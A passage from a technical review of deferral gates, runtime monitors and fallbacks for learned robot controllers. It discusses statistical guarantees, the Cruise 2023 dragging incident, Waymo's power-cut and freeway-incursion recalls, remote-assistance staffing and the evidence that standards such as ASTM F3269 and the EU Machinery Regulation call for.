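- *Soundness* means that, in the new surroundings, the robot's expected loss before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most ε.

A robot that always stops is sound, and one that never stops is complete, so the difficulty is in achieving both.

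The method needs recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, and recordings of only the expert's states in the new environment. The latter could be, for example, dashcam footage from a new city without the steering commands. Such recordings may not exist before a robot goes into use.

The number of runs required is also large. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. For 10% limits on both guarantees with 95% confidence, the formulas require about 50,000 runs with recorded actions, or nearly 500,000 without them. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

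SeqRejectron's data requirement does not grow directly with the length of an episode, because it counts only one event per run, the first disagreement, much as Sinha and colleagues count only the first fault. Until the robot departs from the expert, both follow the same path, so SeqRejectron does not have to account for each step separately. A simpler approach would test each step separately and divide the permitted error among the steps, but the data it needs grows with the square of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 would take 10,000 times as much. Length can still matter for SeqRejectron if longer episodes allow larger total losses or need a more complicated set of policies.

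The main guarantee does not count loss after the robot stops. A car that stops on a railway crossing can satisfy both parts of it, so the guarantee does not show whether the fallback is safe. A separate result counts loss over the rest of the episode, but it assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version of the method in five simulated environments, including a pendulum made 40% heavier and a two-legged walker with its motors cut to 40% of their torque. Each learned policy had only 30 demonstrations, far fewer than the theory requires. Under the training conditions, the expert took over in 1.6% to 6.2% of runs. Under the changed conditions, handing over closed 51% to 99.8% of the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert. But in four of the five environments, a simple vote among the policies or a random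 choice of validators did about as well. The method did not help when a single shove disturbed the walker at the start, because the later states looked familiar.

### Where the assumptions fail

The distance term in the conformal bound is hard to know in advance. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions. Estimating it directly would take many recorded faults from actual use, and engineers want the guarantee before they have that data. Goel and colleagues' bound on how often the robot stops in new surroundings contains a similar distance. After a large shift, their robot might stop in nearly every run.

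This problem occurs in practice. VLA-TuG's results drop on new tasks, and the monitor in the previous section was set to a 5% false-alarm rate but produced 26.5%. According to the study of two-armed robots, its guarantee does not strictly hold in use because surroundings and operators change, hardware wears and sensors drift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions.

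Guaranteeing a limit on missed faults also requires recorded examples of faults. If a robot has one fault in every 500 runs, collecting 20 takes about 10,000 runs. Engineers can cause faults deliberately, for example by dimming the lights, but the mix of recorded faults may then differ from the mix that occurs in use. A kind of fault that nobody has recorded may also get a low score, as the unfamiliar activities did in the tests of classifier confidence.

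The gate changes which states the robot visits. If engineers record calibration runs without a gate, the robot may approach obstacles faster and see them from different positions than it will with the gate on. Sinha and colleagues avoid this mismatch by running the full controller during calibration, including its fallback plans, and triggering the fallback based on the true perception error. They prove that the distance term is then zero if conditions outside the robot also stay the same. Their method requires knowing the robot's true state during calibration, for example from a simulator or motion-capture cameras.

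Even when all the assumptions hold, a guarantee that holds on average over runs may not hold in each situation. Suppose rain causes 90% of faults and the gate catches 99% of them, while glare causes the other 10% and the gate catches only 59%. The gate catches 95% of faults overall, which meets a 5% limit on missed faults. On a robot that works mainly in low sun, it would still miss about two faults in five. Engineers could calibrate separately for glare, but they would need more than 19 recorded glare faults to guarantee the same limit.

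### Monitoring the assumptions and recalibrating

Defenders of these guarantees can reply that explicit assumptions are easier to check and update than implicit ones. A hand-tuned threshold also relies on conditions in use being similar to those in testing, but engineers have no stated assumption to monitor.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check one such condition while the robot runs. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the robot's state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If B's expected value never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value, so a starting value of 0.05 means a risk of at most 5%. But when a network learns B from data, the condition on its expected value may not hold on the real robot.

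The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence against that condition. It starts at 1, and at each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ sets the sensitivity. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the condition is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 during an episode is at most 5%, however many steps it has. This avoids the problem with limits per decision.

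The monitor detects evidence against the certificate rather than predicting danger. Suppose B starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 at every step. With λ = 5, the evidence reaches 20 after 14 steps, when B is 0.75. With λ = 2, it takes 32 steps, but B reaches 1 after 19, so the robot may be in an unsafe state before the alarm. In a test with a vision-language-action policy, Cao and colleagues found that adding the monitors and a fixed intervention reduced unsafe runs.

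VLA-TuG recalibrates its threshold in under 2 ms, and labelling a failed run costs about one cent, but collecting the failures is harder. On a real arm, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few for an ordinary conformal method to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%.

Engineers can also prepare for some changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the data for training and calibrating a *SAFE* probe. On a real arm, its measure of failure detection rose from 0.55 to 0.67 for one policy and from 0.26 to 0.38 for another. This measure covers only the thresholds tested, so it is not directly comparable with the AUROCs in earlier sections. The paper does not assume that the altered runs are statistically interchangeable with the originals,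 so the results show better detection but provide no guarantee for new conditions.

Changing the controller creates a further problem, because people may react to its new behaviour. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that plans around a pedestrian's predicted path. They use recorded runs to calculate how far the pedestrian may stray from that path. Before changing the car's plan, they add a margin for how much the change could alter the pedestrian's movements. After new runs, they repeat the calculation.

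The margin depends on a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car, which is hard to establish for real people. The formula also requires about 600 calibration runs after each update for a 5% risk with 95% confidence. The method was tested only in simulation, with a pedestrian and with a drone. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin because a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next.

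If only the controller changes, part of the shift is easier to calculate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the ratio between the probabilities that a new policy and a safe old one give to each action, using data from the old policy to set this limit. The guarantee assumes that the surroundings stay the same, and the tests involved medical questions and molecular design, not robots.

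Other methods update the threshold continuously, but their guarantees may be weaker. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee of one such method, AdaptNC, covers only the long-run average error. A gate that missed the first 50 faults and caught the next 950 would have a long-run miss rate of 5%, even though it gave no protection during the first 50.

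## Deferral on public roads: stopped cars and remote staff

Most tests of gates have used simulated robots, but driverless taxis already defer on public roads. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole US fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. These cars have no driver on board, so when one cannot continue, it has to stop somewhere, ask a remote worker for help, or both.

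A *minimal risk condition* is the stable stopped state that a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The fallback ends there, as it would in a recovery set, but nobody has to prove that the car is safe. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash, not minimize it, and that the document defining it, SAE J3016, explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car can stop quickly in its lane, but it then blocks traffic. Pulling over clears the lane but requires driving farther with sensors and software that may have just failed.

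Remote staff can either advise a car or drive it. In *remote advice*, a person answers a question, such as whether the way ahead is clear, while the car's software continues to steer, brake and watch for obstacles. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a data link. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), and Waymo's staff answer questions from the car. A late answer leaves an advised car waiting, but a late brake command from a remote driver could cause a collision, since a car at 25 mph travels about 11 m in each second of delay.

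### Cruise, October 2023: a harmful pullover

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
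|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead of both cars |
| −4.8 s | The Cruise car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
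| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car failed to defer before the impact. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. This first prediction was correct, so a gate that checked only the model's confidence in it might not have helped. The car then did not respond to the danger developing in the next lane. Braking as soon as she re-entered its lane would have avoided the impact completely, but the car sent the brake command half a second too late.

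The dragging resulted from a harmful fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact, so it pulled over. The choice of fallback therefore depended on the perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian, and the sensor condition in a recovery set rules out this kind of dependence. The car was already in a stable stopped state and left it to reach a less obstructive one. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car where it was.

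The car also moved again without asking for help. It stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so the remote staff connected during the pullover. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly. The first stop was clearly justified, so this case involved no unnecessary deferral.

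### San Francisco, December 2025: waiting in the road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should proceed, then waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated at some point in the affected area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

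Waymo's response implies that many of these deferrals were unnecessary. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross "more decisively". The number of successful crossings does not give the false-alarm rate, though, because it may include crossings that remote staff had approved.

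The fallback of standing still may have protected each car from a collision at the junction, but it also obstructed other people. A Waymo representative told the state's utilities regulator that stalled cars had blocked emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The city also had trouble getting the cars moved. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). An official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agree that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

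Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park. During the power cut, this was better than waiting at a junction. In the Cruise collision, pulling over caused harm, and the car should have stayed where it was. A fixed rule to always pull over or always stay put would have failed in one of these cases.

### Why requests for help arrive together

On an ordinary day, one car might request help with a double-parked lorry and another with a fallen branch. These requests have separate causes, so they are spread out over the day. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem, and they run similar software with similar thresholds. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars coped well at first, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening.

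According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each asks for help once an hour and needs a remote worker for two minutes. The average number of busy staff is

1,000 × 1 × 2/60 ≈ 33

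If a citywide event raises requests tenfold, the fleet needs about 333 staff. Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs some spare staff even on an ordinary day. With a team of 40, about one request in five would wait, for an average of 18 seconds, according to the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and variable handling times.

If the same 40 people are on duty when requests rise tenfold, they can still answer only 20 requests a minute. Each of the 1,000 cars would then get one answer every 50 minutes. It would spend about 44 of those minutes waiting, two getting help and four driving to the next problem. Once the queue had settled, about 920 cars would be standing still, 880 of them waiting for an answer and 40 getting help. The queue could not grow much further because only about 80 cars would still be driving.

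Sharing staff between cities reduces the increase in staff needed when requests surge in one city. At the same ordinary request rate, a fleet of 4,488 cars keeps about 150 staff busy. If requests from 1,000 cars in one city rise tenfold, the total rises to about 450, so the company needs three times its usual staff instead of ten times. Sharing does not help if the event affects every city, such as a software fault or a failure of the communications network.

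When many cars defer for the same reason, one answer may serve them all. Telling the whole fleet about a power cut could replace thousands of separate questions about dark signals. But if that information is wrong, or leads the cars to cross too readily, they may all make the same mistake. Engineers can also reduce the load on remote staff by making the cars defer less often, but the executed risk may then rise just when conditions are unusual.

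### Closed lanes and police signals, 2026

In most of Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026, the car failed to defer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. In six cases, in Phoenix in April, the cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

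The filing gives two causes, which may have acted together. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. A confidence gate may not help there, because whatever caused the error can also keep the software's confidence high. The software also put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In those cases, a better uncertainty estimate would not have been enough, because the software weighed the risks incorrectly.

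Waymo addressed both causes by improving recognition and giving construction zones higher priority. Its cars now also slow down when they might be in a construction zone, without first having to confirm it. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May and resumed it on 25 June.

Rivers reports that the problem returned, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents.

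At about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass a police *traffic break*, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a human driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably slow down and stay behind the police.

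The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

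A ban of this kind applies to the whole fleet and reduces freeway coverage to zero, whatever any car's own score would have been. It prevents further incursions on freeways, but it also rules out the trips that the cars would have completed there without trouble. Waymo and the regulator chose it because the cars had not shown that they could tell these trips from the ones that would lead to incursions.

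A second recall in November involved what Rivers describes as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Cruise's software had similarly lost track of a pedestrian who was still there. In both cases, a gate that used only the current scene could have classified the way as clear. To avoid this, the car has to store the reason it stopped and set off again only when it has evidence that the reason no longer applies.

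None of these accounts describes an unnecessary deferral or a harmful fallback. The cars kept driving, so there was no fallback to judge.

### How long a person takes to help

After the Cruise collision, remote staff some 700 to 800 miles away connected within five seconds. They still had to understand the scene, decide what to do and send an instruction, and the video was apparently slightly delayed. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 m in five seconds, so a remote worker could seldom stop it from entering a closed freeway lane, though they could help it leave.

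A good view of the scene also doesn't guarantee the right response. The remote staff could see and hear the pedestrian being hit, but 20 minutes later Cruise's incident team labelled the collision minor, based on the remote team's description. It took two hours to upgrade the label. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services. A bystander called them within two minutes, and responders arrived within eight. Cruise's field staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive.

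People at the scene can communicate faster than remote staff can, and a faster connection would not remove that advantage. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), officials from the City & County of San Francisco say that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot are "much faster than AV substitutes". A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way in a few seconds. With a driverless car, the firefighter may first have to reach a remote worker, who then has to work out which car is involved and where it can go.

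Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person on board could have prevented the dragging. Someone already watching the road needs no remote connection and little time to understand what is happening. But that person has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, which people find difficult. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A safety driver who covers 100 miles per shift would encounter such a collision once every 100,000 to 1 million shifts. Most would never see one, although they would deal with many smaller problems.

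Remote staff who answer requests do not have to watch an uneventful road, but they have not seen what led up to the problem. They also depend on the car to send a request, and in the closed lanes, a car that had not recognised the construction zone had nothing to trigger one.

The car needs a safe way to wait for help. Slowing down is often the best start. At 32 mph, a car travels about half as far in five seconds as it would at 65 mph, and needs only about a quarter of the braking distance. Once it has stopped, it also needs a plan in case remote staff don't respond. At a dark traffic signal, it could take its turn as at a four-way stop, or pull over if it can see a clear space. After hitting a person, it should stay still however long the response takes.

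### What crash rates show about deferral

Waymo's strongest reply to these cases is its overall safety record. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers, and that it compares them with statistically comparable human benchmarks, according to Claims Journal. Neither article gives the number of crashes behind the figure or explains how Waymo chose the benchmark. In general, such a comparison divides the crashes by the miles driven for both groups:

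reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

A fair benchmark must use similar roads and count the same kinds of crashes. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing driverless city taxis with all human driving would put the taxis at a disadvantage. Human drivers also often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a company may record every contact its cars make. Serious crashes are a better basis for comparison because they are harder to miss, but they are also rarer, so their rate is less certain.

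The 95% figure covers the cars as they actually operate, including their stops, pullovers and remote staff. If the figure is accurate, it is very unlikely that these fallbacks often cause serious crashes. Replacing the cars with human drivers because they sometimes block a junction could therefore lead to more serious injuries.

But a total for the whole system does not show how well the gate works. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet had passed by December 2025. A 95% reduction would leave one crash, and the total would not show whether it happened because the car failed to defer or because its fallback was harmful. The total could also change quickly, because at the rate Cruise estimated, its pullover fault alone would cause one to ten collisions with a risk of serious injury over the same distance.

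Crash rates also leave out much of the harm described above. A car that delays an ambulance without touching it adds nothing to the crash count, and it adds no miles while it stands still. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn don't count as crashes, although workers could have been in those lanes. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident.

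Taking cars off the road in difficult conditions also affects the comparison, because a company's crash rate may fall without any improvement in how its cars drive. Waymo paused its service during the power cut and later stopped using freeways, while many human drivers carried on. Withdrawing the cars can be a good safety decision, but the benchmark should then cover only the conditions in which they still operate, and the company should report how many trips it gave up.

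## Assembling and judging the evidence for a safety claim

A new robot has no record of 100 million miles to consult, so whoever approves or rejects it has to rely on tests done in advance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely. One reason is that information about uncertainty can get lost between the sensors and the motors.

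### What the developer should show, in order

The developer should start by listing the hazards. For a hospital delivery robot, these might include a bed coming out of a doorway, a glass door, a wet floor and a stretcher that moves faster than the robot. For each hazard, the developer should state how badly someone could be hurt, which sensor would detect it and which fallback would deal with it.

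Next comes the fallback's safe region, or its set of recoverable states. Tests should start from the states in which the gate actually hands over, with the heaviest load and the worst floor the robot will meet. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269, combines this region with the one in which a monitor can detect trouble:

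covered region = (states where a fallback works) ∩ (states where a monitor works)

Suppose braking works on dry floors in any light, and the monitor recognises people on any floor but only in good light. The robot is then covered only on dry floors in good light. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the developer must close any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or rule out operation there. It makes sense to check for gaps separately for each hazard, because a sensor that detects stairs doesn't help the robot avoid a stretcher.

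Once the safe region is known, the developer can measure the gate's miss rate. A miss is a dangerous error by the controller that raises no alarm while the fallback could still prevent the accident. The developer should calculate this rate from dangerous cases alone, because if only 1% of cases are dangerous, a gate that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. With few dangerous cases, the estimate is imprecise. If a gate misses 5 errors out of 100, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

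*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses the share of collisions its predictor misses as its main safety figure, and reports that this share fell from 21% to 14% in simulation "at matched recall". Recall is normally the share of events that a predictor catches, so two predictors with the same recall should miss the same share. The recall and the miss rate must therefore refer to different events, and a reviewer would have to ask which events each one covers.

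F3269 requires the developer to quantify the delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The worst-case delay matters more than the average and can be much longer. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors make neural networks much faster on average but also make their response times highly variable. If a robot moving at 2 m/s takes 0.4 s to react instead of its usual 0.08 s, it travels 0.64 m further before it starts to brake.

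Last comes the collision rate of the whole system, which the developer should predict from the earlier figures before measuring it. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in 1% of encounters, the gate misses 5% of those errors, and the fallback collides in 2% of the dangerous cases it receives. The gate also interrupts 10% of safe encounters, and the fallback collides in 0.05% of those. The predicted collision rate is

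1% × 5% + 1% × 95% × 2% + 99% × 10% × 0.05% = 0.074%

or about 7 collisions in 10,000 encounters. If a trial of that length has 20, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

### When the controller and the gate fail together

The miss rate is the figure most likely to be wrong. In the example, dangerous errors get past the gate in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of encounters. But suppose the gate uses the same camera images as the controller and tends to fail on the same ones. If it then misses 60% of the controller's dangerous errors, they get past it in 0.6% of encounters, twelve times as many. The same gate might still catch 95% of the dangerous scenes that the developer staged to test it, because the developer did not select those scenes from cases where the controller had failed.

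Shared causes matter even when they are uncommon. If they account for a tenth of the controller's errors, and the gate misses 60% of those errors and 5% of the rest, it misses 10.5% overall, about double the 5% it would otherwise miss.

A second gate helps less when the same errors fool both gates. If two gates each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss only 0.25%. Now suppose that 2% of errors, such as those caused by one kind of glare, fool both gates. Each gate still misses 5% overall, but both now miss about 2.1%, roughly eight times the rate for independent gates. Adding a third gate of the same kind would hardly reduce this.

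Separate sensors help when they fail for different reasons. A camera and a laser scanner can both miss a glass door, while an ultrasonic sensor detects the echo from it. But an extra sensor adds to the robot's price and power use, needs calibration and maintenance, and has its own false alarms. If two gates each raise independent false alarms in 5% of safe encounters, and the robot defers whenever either raises an alarm, it defers needlessly in almost 10% of those encounters.

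A separate model is cheaper than a sensor but usually less independent. Two networks trained on the same recordings are affected by the same gaps in that data, so the second needs different training data as well as extra computing time. Several scores from one network add even less independence, since Gaus and colleagues found that they tend to trigger deferral in the same cases.

A shared computer can also cause the gate and the controller to fail together, since a crash or a cyberattack may stop both. Nesti and colleagues note that separate computers avoid this but need duplicate hardware, which may not suit a robot with tight limits on size, weight and power. Their system runs the network in one isolated part of a single chip, and the monitor and fallback in another. This protects the monitor if the network's software fails, but not if a shared sensor gives both parts the same wrong reading.

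A reviewer can look for causes that make both the controller and the gate fail by asking how often the gate misses the controller's errors, broken down by cause. The developer can also create likely causes on purpose, for example by smearing the lens, and check whether both fail at the same time.

### How many trials rare collisions require

If each episode has a chance p of a collision, the chance of n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n clean episodes, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, and more if any collisions occur:

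| Collisions in the trial | 95% upper limit on the rate | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

One robot making 40 deliveries a day would take about two years to complete 30,000 episodes. A fleet of 24, like the one at Toyota Memorial Hospital, would take about a month.

The episodes also have to be independent. If all 30,000 take place in the same 30 corridors, the trial has only 30 independent cases for hazards that depend on a corridor's layout, and up to about 10% of new corridors could still be dangerous.

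The developer must fix the length of the trial in advance and count every collision. A robot with a true collision rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a collision. If the developer starts again after each failed trial and reports only the clean one, the chance of getting a clean trial within ten attempts is about 40%. Starting again is legitimate after a real change to the robot, but episodes from before the change no longer count towards the new version's collision rate.

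Measuring the controller's error rate and the gate's miss rate separately, then multiplying them, saves trials only if the developer can produce dangerous errors faster than they occur naturally. Those errors also have to resemble the natural ones. To show a miss rate below 5%, the developer needs about 60 dangerous errors, all of them caught. If the controller makes such errors in 1% of encounters, collecting 60 takes about 6,000 encounters. Showing directly that fewer than 0.05% of encounters have an uncaught error takes about the same number.

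The strictest safety targets are impossible to verify by direct trials. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one per billion flight hours. Verifying that rate by trial would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. The safety claim therefore has to rest on analysis of the system's parts, which requires assumptions about which parts can fail together.

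### When simulation can stand in

Simulation can replace real trials for causes of failure that the simulator reproduces. Braking is a good example because engineers can measure a robot's friction, load and delay and compare simulated stops with real ones. Simulation is also the only acceptable way to repeat some dangerous cases thousands of times, such as a person stepping out in front of the robot. Engineers can instead test the score by replaying real recordings, although the robot's actions cannot change what happens next in them.

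Before accepting simulated results, a reviewer should ask for the same scenarios run in simulation and on the real robot, including some in which the robot failed. The simulator should predict how often the robot fails and which scenarios cause the failures. Agreement on successful runs alone is weak evidence, since even a crude simulator can reproduce a robot driving down an empty corridor.

Simulation cannot reveal hazards that nobody put into the simulator. Suppose a developer has a million simulated episodes and 3,000 real ones, all without a collision. The simulated episodes put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the rate of collisions from simulated causes. For all other causes, such as a reflective floor that no one modeled, the real episodes give a bound of 1 in 1,000. The bound for the whole system is therefore about 1 in 1,000, and more simulation would not lower it.

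### The figures to report together

A safety report should give coverage, collisions under the controller, collisions under the fallback, false alarms and time in fallback. It should compare these figures with those for never deferring, always deferring and deferring at random at the same rate. In an invented example with 10,000 encounters, the fallback is a remote operator who drives slowly. An encounter takes 10 seconds under the controller and 60 seconds under the operator.

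| Arrangement | Coverage | Collisions under controller | Collisions under fallback | Total collisions | False alarms | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never deferring | 100% | 100 | – | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Always deferring | 0% | – | 50 | 50 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Random deferral | 80% | 80 | 10 | 90 | 1,980 | 60% |
| The gate | 80% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1,920 | 60% |

A developer who left out the collisions under the fallback could claim that the gate cut collisions from 100 to 20. The true total is 60, because another 40 happen under the operator, who receives the hardest encounters. Leaving out the time in fallback would be just as misleading. The robot handles 80% of encounters itself, but each deferral lasts six times as long as a normal encounter, so the operator is in control 60% of the time. A hospital that expected one operator to look after five robots would find that, on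 average, three needed help at once.

Random deferral prevents 10 collisions only because the operator is safer on average. The gate prevents 40, so its score accounts for the other 30. Letting the robot act on its own when the gate allows it leads to 10 more collisions per 10,000 encounters than always deferring. The reviewer has to decide whether the operators' saved time justifies those extra collisions. Comparison with never deferring also matters, because in tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, monitors with good accuracy figures did worse than no intervention.

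Each figure needs its sample size. With 1,000 encounters instead of 10,000, the gate would have about 6 collisions and random deferral about 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer should also explain how it estimated the false alarms, which nobody can observe directly.

### What F3269 requires for aircraft

ASTM, a US-based standards body, wrote F3269 mainly for drones. It covers any "complex function" that has not been through the usual aviation checks, including learned controllers. ASTM approved the current edition in July 2021 and lists it as active. Aviation authorities may accept the approach it describes as part of a developer's case, but following the standard does not in itself certify an aircraft.

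A developer who claims to follow F3269 must work out the covered region and keep the aircraft inside it, quantify the delays, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect and handle failures of the gate and fallback. Other provisions, such as keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing frequent switching, are only recommendations. F3269 also advises against using a gate to make up for a poorly designed controller.

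The standard sets no maximum for missed errors, false alarms or collisions. The developer chooses the false-alarm rate and writes it into the aircraft's specification. A safety assessment determines how rigorously the developer must check the gate and the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues, describing a draft of this edition, say these checks should be as strict as those the controller itself would otherwise have needed. If a controller's failure could destroy the aircraft, its gate and fallback need the highest level of assurance.

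Under F3269, the gate and the fallback may use only data that the developer can vouch for, and any other data must first pass checks of range and consistency. This is a problem for gates that use a learned confidence score. The checks can establish that the score lies between 0 and 1 and does not change erratically, but a network that consistently reports high confidence when it is wrong would still pass them.

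### What the European machinery rules require

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before then can stay on sale. The regulation covers factory robots and most mobile robots, but not aircraft or type-approved road vehicles.

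The regulation requires that errors in a machine's control logic not lead to hazardous situations. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a protected enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, and some machines need both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders, so calling a person cannot be the robot's only safeguard. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area, directly or by camera.

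Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". They must stay within their defined task and space, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning and performs a safety function. This requirement could apply to a learned gate even if it does not apply to the controller, because the gate is there to reduce a risk.

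However, the European Union regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its introduction exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A network whose weights are fixed before sale does not learn in use, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line either. The introduction also gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for independent assessment, and a fixed network has both. A developer should settle early with the assessment body whether such a network counts as self-evolving. Even if it does not, the gate may belong to another regulated category, such as devices that detect people.

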